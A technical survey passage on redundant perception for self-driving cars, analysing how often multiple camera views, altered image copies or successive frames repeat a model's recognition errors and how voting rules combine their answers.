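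Small turns away from a familiar pose seem to do little harm to recognition. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave five networks a choice of two labels for each picture. The networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned 10° from their usual pose. They were right on 99.6% of upright objects but only 67.1% of objects in unusual poses. The researchers had picked nearly half of those unusual poses because another network failed on them.

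These experiments suggest that a difference of a degree or two in pose will seldom change the model's answer, right or wrong, though none of them isolated a turn of 0.6°. If so, two cameras on one car will usually share any error caused by an awkward pose. When their answers differ for a distant object, the cause is more likely to be an obstruction, a reflection, the background or dirt.

### Current models

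Some newer models are much less sensitive to pose. In the test by Ollikka and colleagues, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 scored about 97% and 98% on unusual poses, close to the 98.9% that people scored with unlimited time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same period, scored 84.8% and 62.5%.

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) used an image generator to turn and move the objects in 300 photographs. Random changes reduced the accuracy of the model OpenCLIP from 98.0% to 62.6%, and a version about 17 times larger scored only 63.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy at answering questions about pictures fell from 75.4% to 56.3%. Flaws in the generated pictures may explain part of the drop. However, when the researchers reproduced some especially difficult poses with 12 real objects, OpenCLIP recognised the objects in only 51% of the video frames, compared with 100% of the ordinary photographs.

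Thin objects remain difficult. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared networks that turn images into numerical descriptions. The networks performed worse the further a new view was from their reference views. DINOv3 generally did best, but from extreme angles it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands.

In models that control robots, the effect of a new viewpoint depends heavily on training. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which moving the camera reduced the success rate from over 90% to below 30%. In *G³VLA* (2026), a model trained with 16 camera positions succeeded 86.1% of the time from those positions and 80.6% from eight new ones. Extra training on the geometry of the scene raised these figures to 89.1% and 87.0%, narrowing the gap from 5.5 points to 2.1.

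An engineer could also give both images to one vision-language model and ask for a single answer, but the model would then have to connect the two images, which current models often fail to do. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that both open and proprietary models struggle to match objects across views, combine partial evidence and notice inconsistencies. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models scored 84% when asked whether an object had rotated, but 37% and 39% on two tasks that asked how far. Guessing would score 33% on those two tasks, and people scored around 90%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern. Running the model separately on each image and comparing the answers in ordinary software avoids this weakness.

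### A second view or a second model

The cause of an error also affects whether a second view or a second model is more likely to correct it. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested nine networks on images of 8,200 household objects, taken every 5° around each object. They looked for views from which a small camera movement sharply changed a network's internal description of the object. Most of these views were either accidental or unusual, and the unusual ones were probably rare in training. With a simple classifier added, the network DINOv2 was right on 95% of stable views, 76% of unusual ones and 72% of accidental ones.

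The nine networks had fairly similar sets of accidental views, with an average overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap for unusual views was only 0.12. This makes sense because a painting seen edge-on looks like a line to any network, while which views are unusual depends on the training pictures. It suggests that a second model will help more with unusual views, and that accidental views require a camera in another place. Even 0.12 is well above chance, since only 3% of all views counted as unstable. The overlaps measure unstable descriptions, which often but not always lead to wrong answers.

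Whether two models' errors are related can be judged only by comparing the second model's error rate on inputs the first got wrong with its ordinary error rate. Alcorn and colleagues report that AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. But AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong, so the result is hardly evidence of dependence. Ollikka and colleagues provide better evidence. Their five networks erred on 20% of the unusual poses that another network, EfficientNet, had recognised, but on 46% of those it had failed on.

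### Fewer errors, but more of them shared

Developers can make a model less sensitive to viewpoint by training it on difficult views. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) did this with several classifiers in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* and report significant improvements. The model then makes fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may occur in every view, because the training mainly removes errors that a second camera could have corrected.

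Suppose 2% of scenes contain a kind of object that the model never learned and gets wrong from every viewpoint. In the other 98%, it gets 10% of views wrong before the extra training and 1% afterwards, and its errors on different views of the same scene are independent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on one view (f) | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Both views wrong (βf) | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Repeat-error rate (β) | 0.25 | 0.67 |

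The training is worthwhile because it lowers both error rates. But the second view avoids three-quarters of the errors before training and only a third afterwards, so a β measured on an old model may be too low for its replacement. An increase in β does not necessarily mean that a system is less safe, since in this example the system becomes safer as β rises.

Alcorn and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained AlexNet on difficult poses. Its error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for objects it had trained on, but was still 89.2% for other objects of the same kinds.

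A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Fan and colleagues tested whether models could name simple objects from 90 classes while varying each object's position, size, orientation and background. They scored accuracy separately from robustness, which measured how little the answers and their quality changed. When the orientation changed, GPT-4o scored 100 for robustness but was right only 29.8% of the time. One version of LLaVA 1.6 also scored 100 for robustness but was right only 1.9% of the time. A second view would add little to such a model.

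Ruan and colleagues describe a way to calculate how far the viewpoint can move with a formal guarantee that the model's answer won't change. The model gives the same answer for any two cameras within that range, so if it is wrong for one, it is wrong for the other too.

### Errors that all views share

If an object's type is missing from the training data, a classifier may have no correct label for it, in which case every view gives a wrong answer and β is 1. Comparing the answers may still reveal the problem if the wrong labels differ. Alcorn and colleagues found that the median object received 240 different wrong labels with high confidence as its pose changed. Views from widely separated directions might therefore produce different labels for an unknown object, whereas cameras 0.6° apart would probably produce the same wrong label. A detector may return no box in either image, which leaves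 nothing to compare.

Fog reduces contrast with distance. Under the usual definition of visibility, a dark object at the limit of visibility keeps 5% of its contrast against the sky. If visibility is 100 m, a pedestrian 50 m away keeps about 22% of their contrast for every camera on the car. For a roadside camera 10 m away, the pedestrian would keep about 74%. Fog is therefore a shared cause of errors mainly for cameras at similar distances from the pedestrian.

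Darkness also affects all cameras on a car at once. Each sensor has its own random noise, so a second image can help a little with borderline cases, but a pedestrian who reflects almost no light barely shows up in either image. Alcorn and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy between bright, medium and dark renderings, but the classifier was wrong about nearly all of their random poses even in good light, so the result doesn't show that darkness is harmless.

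At a great distance, neither image contains enough detail. In an image 2,000 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall at 100 m is only about 30 pixels tall, and a second camera of the same type shows the pedestrian at about the same size. Fan and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as objects became smaller, until it reached a minimum. A longer lens or a nearer camera would give more detail.

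Some objects are ambiguous from almost every side. A shop dummy, for example, looks like a person from the front, the back and the side. A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus misleads both of a following car's cameras in the same way. Comparing the two images could show that the photograph is flat, because points at different depths shift by different amounts between them. A model that processes each image separately cannot make this comparison.

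Faults in shared equipment or software can make two good views fail together. If both cameras use the same exposure control, both images may be too bright when the car leaves a tunnel. If the software crops or resizes every image incorrectly, the model receives bad input from every view. A calibration error, meaning a wrong record of where a camera is or which way it points, can make the system place a correctly detected pedestrian in the wrong lane. If both cameras share a mount that has shifted, the pedestrian positions they report may be wrong by similar amounts and still agree.

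People can deliberately alter an object so that a model misclassifies it. Alcorn and colleagues cite other researchers' work in which such an object kept misleading a model across a wide range of camera views. A low β measured on ordinary objects therefore doesn't show that two cameras will protect against objects altered this way.

### When the repeat-error rate should be low

β should be low when most of the model's errors come from causes that affect only one image. For two cameras on the same car, these include obstructions close to one camera, dirt on one lens, reflections, and backgrounds that differ between the views. Even a short baseline can help with these. It is much less useful against errors caused by an object's pose, since a bad range of viewpoints can be many degrees wide.

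To correct pose errors, the second camera must view the object from a substantially different direction, and the model must be able to recognise the object from there. A roadside view of a car's side would probably meet both conditions, because cars often appear side-on in training pictures. A view from directly above might be just as different but much less familiar to the model. The second camera's error rate would then be high, and so would β, even if the two cameras' errors were independent.

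The cameras should also share as few causes of error as possible. Separate exposure controls and mounts remove some of these causes. A different lens or a nearer position can reduce errors caused by distance, and a nearer position also reduces those caused by fog. None of these measures helps with a kind of object that the model has never learned to recognise. For the same two cameras, β may be low in a city on a clear day, where most errors come from parked vans and reflections, and high on a foggy motorway.

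## Altered copies and successive frames from a single camera

A system with one camera can give its model more than one input by using altered copies of an image or frames from different moments. Altered copies add no information about the scene, and cropping or adding noise removes some. A later frame may add information. For example, a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry may become visible once the camera, the pedestrian or the lorry has moved.

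An altered copy can still correct an error if the original image contained enough information to classify it correctly. For example, a classifier may label a picture of a red light amber when the picture lies close to the boundary between the two labels, and a small alteration can then move it to the red side. The same alteration won't correct the label of an image that lies far on the wrong side of the boundary.

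### Handwritten digits

Machida tested the idea in 2019 on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. He trained a small neural network on 60,000 digits and tested it on another 10,000. He then gave the same network three altered versions of the test images: one shifted two pixels to the left, one rotated clockwise by 20° and one with random noise.

The network misread 109 of the original digits. Machida does not report β for the altered copies, but it can be calculated from his figures for coverage, the share of digits that the network read correctly in at least one version. Coverage was 0.9930 for the original and shifted images together, so the network misread 70 digits in both versions, and β is 70/109, or 0.64.

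| Alteration | Errors on the copies | Errors on both | β | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 393 | 70 | 0.64 | 39 | 323 |
| Rotation | 691 | 76 | 0.70 | 33 | 615 |
| Noise | 128 | 93 | 0.85 | 16 | 35 |

If the errors on original and shifted digits were independent, the network would have misclassified only about four digits both times. It actually misclassified about 16 times as many. The factor is about 10 for rotation and about 67 for noise.

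Every alteration introduced more errors than it corrected. The network was right on either the original or the shifted copy, but not both, in 362 cases, and in 323 of these (89%) it was right on the original. The figure was 95% for rotation and 69% for noise. A system that had only the two conflicting answers to choose between would therefore do best to always trust the original, and so would gain nothing from the copy. Disagreement with the shifted copy could still serve as a warning. It would flag at least 39 of the 109 errors, but it would also raise 323 false alarms.

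The results differ greatly between digits, which the totals don't show. The web page of the Laboratory for System Dependability illustrates the method with the digit 0, for which the network misclassified only one of 980 images in all three forms (original, noisy and rotated). For the digit 4, rotation corrected none of the network's five errors and added 100 new ones. Ammann and Knight require a re-expressed input to keep its meaning, which is hard to ensure when a tilted digit may resemble a different one.

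Only 43 digits were misread in all four versions, which puts coverage at 0.9957. Certainty, the share of digits that the network read correctly in every version, fell from 0.9891 to 0.9027.

Machida also trained a second, slightly deeper network, which did better than any of the alterations. It misread 89 digits, including 46 of the 109 that the first network misread, so it corrected 63 errors and introduced 43. The second network required another round of training, whereas anyone can try an alteration in an afternoon. Machida recommends testing altered copies before building more models.

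The alterations in this experiment were quite strong. A shift of two pixels is 7% of the width of a digit image, equivalent to about 140 pixels in a picture 2,000 pixels wide.

In the 2025 talk, Machida compared six two-part systems. Each part ran one of two older networks, LeNet or AlexNet, on either original or noisy images of digits, and the system gave an answer only if both parts agreed. The share of wrong outputs ranged from 0.33% to 0.84%, depending on which network received which images.

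### Traffic signs

Machida repeated the 2019 experiment on 2,520 photographs of 62 kinds of Belgian traffic sign. The network misread 130 of the originals, 605 of the shifted copies, 551 of the rotated ones and 142 of the noisy ones. β is 0.84 for shift (109/130) and 0.78 for rotation (102/130). For noise, β is between 0.95 and 0.98, because the number of shared errors is 123 when calculated from the published certainty and 127 when calculated from the published coverage.

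Altered copies thus corrected a smaller share of the errors on signs than on digits. The joint error rate with shift was nevertheless closer to what independence predicts for signs, at 3.5 times the predicted rate, against 16 times for digits. This ratio equals β divided by the error rate on the copies. Because the network misread 24% of the shifted signs, the ratio could not have exceeded 4.2 even if the shift had corrected no errors.

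The results for stop signs were worse still. The network misread 3 of the 45 stop signs, and the same 3 failed under every alteration. The copies also added new errors, with 13 of the shifted signs and 31 of the rotated ones misread. Certainty fell from 0.93 to 0.29 while coverage did not improve, and Machida concludes that altered copies are not a good option in such a case. Three errors are too few to say much about stop signs in general. But the three images contained enough information to be read correctly, because a differently built network read all 45. That network made nearly twice as many errors as the first across all types of sign.

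### Newer classifiers change their answers less often

*Prune-and-Merge* (2026) reports how often two versions of the vision transformer, a widely used type of image classifier, change their answers when the image changes.

| Alteration | ViT-Base | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Colour change | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Rotation | 4.7% | 18.6% |

These figures put a lower limit on β. A copy can correct an error only by changing the answer, so if the answer changes on a share c of all images, β is at least 1 − c/f. *StableTTA* (2026) lists an error rate of 18.9% for ViT-B/16, a network of the same general design as ViT-Base. If ViT-Base had the same error rate, β would be at least 0.94 for mirror images and 0.75 for rotated ones. If the model is also equally accurate on mirrored and ordinary pictures, the limit for mirror images rises to 0.97, because there must then be as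 many new errors as corrections, so at most half of the changes can be corrections.

The larger model's predictions change less than the smaller one's under all three alterations, so an altered copy can correct fewer of the model's errors. Training on difficult viewpoints involves the same trade-off.

### Averaging over altered copies

The most common use of altered copies is test-time augmentation. The model processes several altered copies of an image, and software averages the model's probabilities for each label and picks the label with the highest average. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) found that this method corrected more answers than it made wrong for every network tested, though the number it made wrong was still sizeable. To reduce these errors, the paper proposes learning from data how much weight to give each alteration.

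Altered copies have little net effect on the accuracy of good current classifiers. In *StableTTA*, combining predictions from ten flipped or cropped copies changed the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and the older ResNet50 by less than 0.4 percentage points from a baseline of about 81%. Stronger geometric changes lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 4 to 4.6 points.

*Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) explains when averaging helps. For squared error, the following relation always holds:

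error of the average = average error of the copies − spread of the answers around their average

Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.5 on an altered copy. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average probability is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. This is lower than 0.13 by 0.04, the variance of the two probabilities, and there is always such a reduction when the answers differ. But 0.09 is still far worse than the 0.01 from the original alone. Averaging improves on the original only if the model does nearly as well on the copies and still gives different answers, and alterations strong enough to change its answers often make it much less accurate.

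Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, derive a related result for a yes-or-no question and two views. Let f₁ be the error rate on the original, f₂ the error rate on the copy and d the share of images on which the two answers differ. In these terms, averaging the two answers changes the error by:

(f₂ − f₁)/2 − d/4

The first part is the error added by using a worse image, and the second is the error removed by diversity. Averaging helps if d is more than twice the gap between the error rates. We can apply this to Machida's digits by treating each answer as right or wrong. Shift then raises the error by 0.5 percentage points and rotation by 1.3, while noise lowers it by 0.03.

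Even that small gain depends on how errors are scored. Under squared error, averaging one right and one wrong answer counts as a quarter of an error. If the system instead picked one of the two at random, it would be wrong half the time, and the d/4 term would drop out of the formula. A copy with a higher error rate than the original would then always do harm. Real classifiers give probabilities, so averaging can favour the more confident answer. Its benefit therefore depends largely on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

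Bai and colleagues consider ordinary alterations too limited and use an image generator instead. Their method distorts the picture, adds noise and has the generator restore it with the original as a guide, which produces a similar object in a somewhat different pose. They tested it on models that had to sort pictures into five unfamiliar classes from only one or a few examples of each. With one example per class, one network's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.1% with one generated variant, 69.0% with two and 69.3% with three. The generator contributes what it learned about objects from other pictures, so the method resembles adding a second model. However, it adds no information about the particular scene, so if a lorry hides the traffic light, the generator can only guess the light's colour.

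### When averaging lowers accuracy

Averaging can also lower accuracy sharply. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested four models on three collections of medical images, averaging predictions over 50 copies altered by random flips, crops, small rotations and changes of brightness. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest drop was for ResNet-18 on images of bowel tissue, from 87.0% to 55.4%. The only gain was 1.6 points, for the same network on images of skin lesions.

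According to the paper's abstract, the loss grows with the number of copies, but the detailed results mostly differ. For the two convolutional networks, the type that suffered most, accuracy fell sharply, by up to 43 points, when a single altered copy replaced the original, and partly recovered as Medeiros added more copies. This pattern suggests a systematic error, since averaging removes random variation between copies but not a mistake that most of them provoke.

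Medeiros attributes much of the loss to batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside a network using averages recorded during training. The networks had trained only on unaltered images, so the recorded averages did not suit the altered ones. The evidence is mixed. Recalculating the averages almost eliminated ResNet-18's loss on blood cells but made results worse on bowel tissue, and two simpler models without batch normalisation also lost about 8 to 9 points on blood cells. Medeiros also gives a more general explanation, that rotating or cropping such tiny images disturbs the fine texture on which the diagnosis depends. The images were only 28 pixels wide, like Machida's digits, and larger ones would probably suffer less.

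The choice of alteration mattered more than the method of combining the answers. On blood cells, ResNet-18 scored 95.7% without altered copies, 90.1% with changes of brightness, contrast and sharpness, and 88.1% with geometric changes. Averaging, voting and weighting by confidence gave similar results. Including the original image helped when there were few copies. With one copy, it cut the loss from 21.1 points to 2.6, but with ten or more, the original had too little weight to matter much.

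### Altered copies in object detection

For a detector, the alteration can be limited to one object. Sahu, Sural and colleagues (2025), in *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, recolour each object that the detector YOLOv8 has found, leave the background unchanged and run the detector again. They then measure how much the detector's confidence and the box's position vary. On 1,484 street images, the variance in confidence was about four times as high for false detections as for real objects.

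Discarding the unstable detections removed about 32% of the false ones and kept 95% of the real ones. Sahu and colleagues also used the test to find more objects. They lowered the detector's confidence threshold, which let in many more boxes, both real and false, and then discarded the unstable ones. This gave 4,156 correct detections and 908 false ones, compared with 3,349 and 938 for the ordinary detector. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, since Sahu and colleagues tuned the settings on the same images. The method also can't recolour a pedestrian for whom the detector returns no box, even at the lower threshold.

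The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain DIVRED* uses altered copies of the whole image to check for both hardware faults and the model's own errors. Redundant computers in safety-critical systems normally perform the same calculation on the same data, and their results should match bit for bit. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* argues that object detection doesn't need an exact match, because two bounding boxes can differ slightly and both be right. The redundant runs can therefore process slightly different images, and comparing their results may reveal both kinds of error.

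The center published its code as *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024). The program runs the detector YOLOv4 on two or three versions of an image and offers 17 ways to alter the image. It then reverses any flip or shift so that the detected boxes line up, and merges the results by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. Users can also inject a calculation fault into one run, or into all runs at the same point.

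The default alterations are much milder than Machida's, with a shift of five pixels and a rotation of 0.8°. Mild alterations are enough for detecting temporary hardware faults, since a fault in one run would show up even if the images were identical. They introduce few new recognition errors but probably correct few as well, just as noise had both the fewest new errors and the highest β in Machida's experiments. The alteration must also suit the task. For example, mirroring suits cars better than turn arrows, because it reverses an arrow's direction.

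### Successive frames as a check on hardware

*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) presents DiverseAV, which uses successive sensor frames instead of altered copies of one frame. It runs two copies of the same driving software, one on the even-numbered frames and the other on the odd-numbered ones, so each does about half the work. A monitor compares their throttle, brake and steering commands over a short period. It raises an alarm if the commands differ by more than they ever did during fault-free training drives at a similar speed and acceleration.

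Two copies of the software process successive frames to catch hardware faults in the processors. The frames show almost the same scene, but the bits that store their pixels differ greatly. When a grey pixel's brightness changes from 95 to 96, for example, 18 of its 24 bits change. A temporary fault affects only one copy. A permanent fault affects both, but it usually corrupts their results differently because they process different bits.

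Jha and colleagues tested DiverseAV by injecting faults into the graphics processor in three simulated emergencies, such as a car ahead braking hard. DiverseAV detected about 87% of the faults that threatened safety, and 87% of its alarms were correct. A monitor that looked for sudden jumps in the commands of a single copy detected 52% of those faults, and 17% of its alarms were correct. DiverseAV gave no false alarms in drives without faults.

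These results don't cover recognition errors, which Jha and colleagues explicitly exclude. The design works because both frames should lead to nearly the same driving decision. But if both frames mislead the model in the same way, for example if both copies miss a pedestrian and keep driving, the commands agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

### How long recognition errors last

A later frame can correct a recognition error only if the error has ended by the time that frame is taken. The videos that Dong and colleagues filmed around especially bad viewpoints show that an error can last through a good deal of camera movement, though ordinary errors may be much shorter. The bit differences in DiverseAV don't show how long errors last, because a pixel can change in most of its bits without changing what the model recognises.

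The effect of persistence on β is easy to calculate for successive frames. Suppose an error lasts L frames on average. Each run of wrong frames has one last frame, which a correct one follows, so:

β = 1 − 1/L

At 30 frames per second, an error that lasts half a second covers 15 frames. β is then 0.93, and only one wrong answer in 15 is followed by a correct one in the next frame. Even when errors last only two frames on average, β is 0.5.

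For frames further apart, we need an assumption about how errors end. The simplest is that an error is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted, and that new errors begin in the same random way. If errors last T seconds on average, β for two frames t seconds apart is:

β = f + (1 − f) × e^(−t/τ), where τ = (1 − f)T

β starts at 1 for simultaneous frames and falls towards f, the value for independent errors. The following table uses an error rate of 2%.

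| Time between frames | Distance covered at 100 km/h | β if errors last 0.5 s | β if errors last 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 s | 0.9 m | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 s | 2.8 m | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 s | 14 m | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 1 s | 28 m | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 2 s | 56 m | 0.04 | 0.37 |

A longer gap between frames also makes the two views differ more. To a camera moving at 100 km/h, a pedestrian who starts 50 m ahead and 3 m to the side of its path appears about 38% taller after half a second, and the viewing angle has changed by 1.3°, about as much as between two cameras 1.2 m apart. After a single frame, the pedestrian appears only 2% taller and the angle has changed by less than 0.1°.

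The car doesn't have to wait for a second frame if it compares the newest one with one from half a second ago. But the older frame shows the pedestrian from further away, so the model is more likely to get it wrong. And if the pedestrian has only just stepped out from behind a van, no earlier frame shows them, so the car has to wait for the next one. At 100 km/h, it travels 14 m in half a second.

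Real errors also vary more in duration than the formula assumes. Some last for a frame or two, while others, such as those on a kind of vehicle missing from the training data, may last for as long as the object is in view. If half of all wrong frames belong to these lasting errors, β can't fall below 0.5, however far apart the frames are. Engineers therefore can't predict β at long intervals from the average duration alone, and would have to measure it on labelled video for each interval they intend to use. The measured value would also depend on the car's speed. When the car is waiting at a junction, its own movement no longer changes the view, so a misread sign on the far side may stay misread until the car drives off.

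## Turning several answers into one decision

A car with several views of a traffic light still needs one answer about its colour. The rule that combines the views' answers determines which errors reach the rest of the car, and a poor rule can cancel the benefit of a low repeat-error rate. Rules also differ in where their reliability falls between certainty (how often every view is right) and coverage (how often at least one view is right).

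### Any view, most views or all views

The simplest rules count how many views report an object. Nagao and Machida compare three of them for detectors.

The affirmative rule accepts an object if any view reports it. The system misses a real pedestrian only if every view does, but it also accepts every view's false detections. The unanimous rule accepts an object only if all views report it. This removes any false detection that is absent from at least one view, but the system loses a real pedestrian if even one view misses them. The consensus rule accepts an object if at least half of the views report it. That means two out of three views, but only one out of two, so with two views the rule is identical to the affirmative rule.

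A classifier gives a label for every image, so requiring all views to agree means giving no answer when the labels differ. In Machida's 2019 experiment, the network read 42 of 45 stop signs correctly, but requiring matching answers on the original and all three altered copies would have discarded 29 of those correct readings. This rule might also have missed the three errors, because the network may have given the same wrong label each time.

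### A stop sign and a false obstacle

Suppose a detector misses 5% of stop signs in any one view, 2% in both views of any given pair and 1.2% in all three views. On a clear road, it reports an obstacle that isn't there in 1% of scenes in any one view, 0.2% in both views of any given pair and 0.1% in all three.

| Rule | Stop signs missed | False obstacles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One view only | 5% | 1% |
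| Any of three views | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Two of three views | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| All three views | 10.2% | 0.1% |

The affirmative rule, which accepts a report from any view, misses the fewest stop signs but accepts more false obstacles than a single camera does. The unanimous rule, which requires all three views to agree, nearly eliminates false obstacles but misses twice as many stop signs as a single camera. The majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single camera, but it misses three times as many signs as the affirmative rule and accepts four times as many false obstacles as the unanimous rule.

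An engineer can use different rules for different classes, such as the affirmative rule for stop signs and a majority for obstacles. Within the obstacle class, though, no rule that only counts reports can distinguish a real pedestrian whom two of three cameras miss from a shadow that one camera mistakes for a pedestrian, because both produce one box and two blanks.

Whether the car should brake when only one view reports an obstacle depends on how common real and false reports are and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the detector misses real obstacles as often as it misses stop signs, and 1% of scenes contain one. Exactly one view then reports a real obstacle in 0.024% of all scenes and a false one in about 2.1%. That is about 87 false reports for every real one, so braking on a single report makes sense only if hitting the obstacle is at least 87 times as bad as braking unnecessarily.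 This may well be true of a pedestrian, but it isn't true of a plastic bag.

Nagao and Machida suggest using the affirmative or consensus rule when coverage is high and the unanimous rule when certainty is high. Their evidence for the unanimous rule is weak. They tested 56 combinations of two or three different models on the same images, and the affirmative rule scored higher than the unanimous one every time, even for the combinations with the highest certainty. They used mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors. Missed objects and false detections both lower mAP, but false boxes with low confidence lower it only slightly, so it tends to favour rules that keep every box. A car that brakes for false boxes needs to be evaluated with a measure that counts those events directly.

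### What a car can do when its views disagree

When two views give different colours for the same traffic light, Machida recommends that the system either discard the answers or alert a higher-level component.

Discarding conflicting answers usually means waiting for new images. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, describe a voter that does this for up to three models. With two or three working models, it needs two matching answers and otherwise skips the decision. With one, it accepts the answer unchecked. The same scheme would suit one model with three cameras, one or two of which might fail.

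Safety-critical systems usually limit the number of skips in a row, as Wen and colleagues note. At 30 frames per second, ten skips take a third of a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 9 m. If recognition errors end at random and last half a second on average, about half would last longer than ten skips.

The car can instead act on the more cautious answer, for example by treating a light as red if either view shows red. In the earlier example, with an error rate of 2% in each view and a β of 0.3, the car would miss 0.6% of red lights, but it may stop at up to 3.4% of green lights, compared with 2% for a single camera. This works for traffic lights because stopping unnecessarily is usually less harmful than running a red light. On a motorway, braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a collision from behind, so it isn't obvious which answer is more cautious.

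A milder response can be a good compromise. Braking at 2 m/s² for one second slows the car by about 7 km/h, which is unlikely to endanger anyone behind, and gives the system 30 more frames to settle the question. The car can also use a source that doesn't share the cameras' weaknesses, such as radar for an obstacle or a stored map for a stop sign. If the disagreement continues, the car may have to hand control to the driver or pull over. Both take time, so they are poorly suited to a sudden disagreement about something 30 m ahead.

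### When a majority beats the best view

A vote among three views can be less accurate than the best of the three alone. To see when, we can compare the two case by case. If the best view is right and at least one other view is also right, the vote is right as well. If the best view is wrong and at least one other is also wrong, the vote fails too. The vote differs from the best view in only two situations:

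- Only the best view errs. The other two outvote it, which corrects the error.
- The best view is right and the other two err. They outvote it, which introduces an error.

A majority vote among three views is more accurate than the best single view if the best view is the only one wrong more often than it is the only one right.

Machida derived this condition in 2019 for three models, using the sets of inputs on which each one errs. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are those sets, and E₁ belongs to the best model, the number of inputs on which at least two models err is:

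|E₁∩E₂| + |E₁∩E₃| + |E₂∩E₃| − 2|E₁∩E₂∩E₃|

The last term corrects for inputs that defeat all three models, which appear in all three pairs but should count once. Subtracting this total from |E₁|, the number of errors the best model makes alone, leaves the inputs on which only the best model errs minus those on which only the other two err. The vote is an improvement if the result is positive. (The calculation counts a vote as failed whenever two answers are wrong, even if they differ. A system that falls back on the best model when all three answers differ would do slightly better.)

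His counterexample used three classifiers on the 10,000 handwritten digits. The best, the small neural network, misread 109 of them. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, misread 293, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between the classes, misread 296. The following counts come from the overlaps he published.

| Neural network | Other two models | Digits | Effect of the vote |
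|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both right | 9,561 | None |
| Right | One wrong | 226 | None |
| Right | Both wrong | 104 | Introduces an error |
| Wrong | Both right | 20 | Corrects an error |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 89 | None |

The vote corrected 20 of the network's errors but introduced 104 new ones, for a total of 193. Its accuracy was 0.9807, compared with 0.9891 for the network alone. The standard formula for three models with independent errors predicts an accuracy of 0.9985, or 15 errors.

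If the errors had been independent, two weaker partners with the same error rate would have improved on the network as long as that rate was below about 9.5%, and these two each misread only 3% of the digits. But they misread 170 of the same digits, when independent errors would have overlapped on about nine. That overlap is enough to rule out a gain. A majority is wrong whenever two members are wrong, so a vote can't be more accurate than its best member if the other two fail together more often than the best one fails at all.

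### Weak views can fail the same test

The condition also applies to one model with three views. Suppose the model errs on 2% of images from a central camera and 10% of images from each of two badly placed side cameras. If β between the side cameras is 0.3, the model errs on both side images in 3% of scenes. The vote is then wrong at least that often, and the car would do better with the central camera alone.

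Machida's altered images clearly fail the test. With the original, shifted and rotated digits as the three views, a vote could correct at most 33 errors, the number that rotation corrected, and would introduce at least 74. Shifting and rotation together caused 938 new errors, but on no more than 864 different digits, so at least 74 digits must have been misclassified in both copies. By the same calculation, a vote on the traffic signs could correct at most 21 errors and would introduce at least 214.

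When all three views are equally good, the result depends on β. Wen and Machida (2022), in *Reliability Model and Analysis for Triple-model with Triple-input Machine Learning System*, give a formula for one model with three inputs and a majority vote. If the views have the same error rate f and each pair has the same β, it becomes:

failure rate of the vote = βf(3 − 2β)

The vote's failure rate is lower than f, the rate for a single view, only if β is below 0.5. With f = 2% and β = 0.3, the vote fails 1.44% of the time. With β = 0.6, it fails 2.16% of the time, more often than a single view.

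The formula assumes that once the model has failed on one view, its errors on the other two are independent. If some scenes are harder than others, that isn't true, and the formula is somewhat too pessimistic. For the earlier example with 90% easy and 10% hard scenes, it gives a failure rate of 5.4%, when the correct figure is 5.0%. If errors are independent within a scene of difficulty θ, the vote lowers the error rate there by:

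θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)

The gain is largest when θ is about 0.2, disappears at 0.5 and becomes a loss above that. Voting therefore helps most in moderately difficult scenes.

Wen and Machida also find that systems with two models and two inputs tend to be more reliable than those with three of each. They attribute this to the decision rule, under which a two-part system fails only if both parts err but a three-part system fails if any two do. With one model and equal views, the probability of failure is βf for two views and βf(3 − 2β) for three, so the two-view system is never less reliable. But it gains this advantage by giving no answer when the views disagree. Adding a third view produces more answers but also more wrong ones, which may be worthwhile for a car that can't safely go without an answer.

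Giving the best of three views extra weight doesn't help much. If it outweighs the other two combined, it always wins. If it weighs less than that, the other two still outvote it whenever they agree, as they would with equal weights, so the weights matter only when all three answers differ. To do better, the system has to change the weights from image to image.

### Averaging the scores

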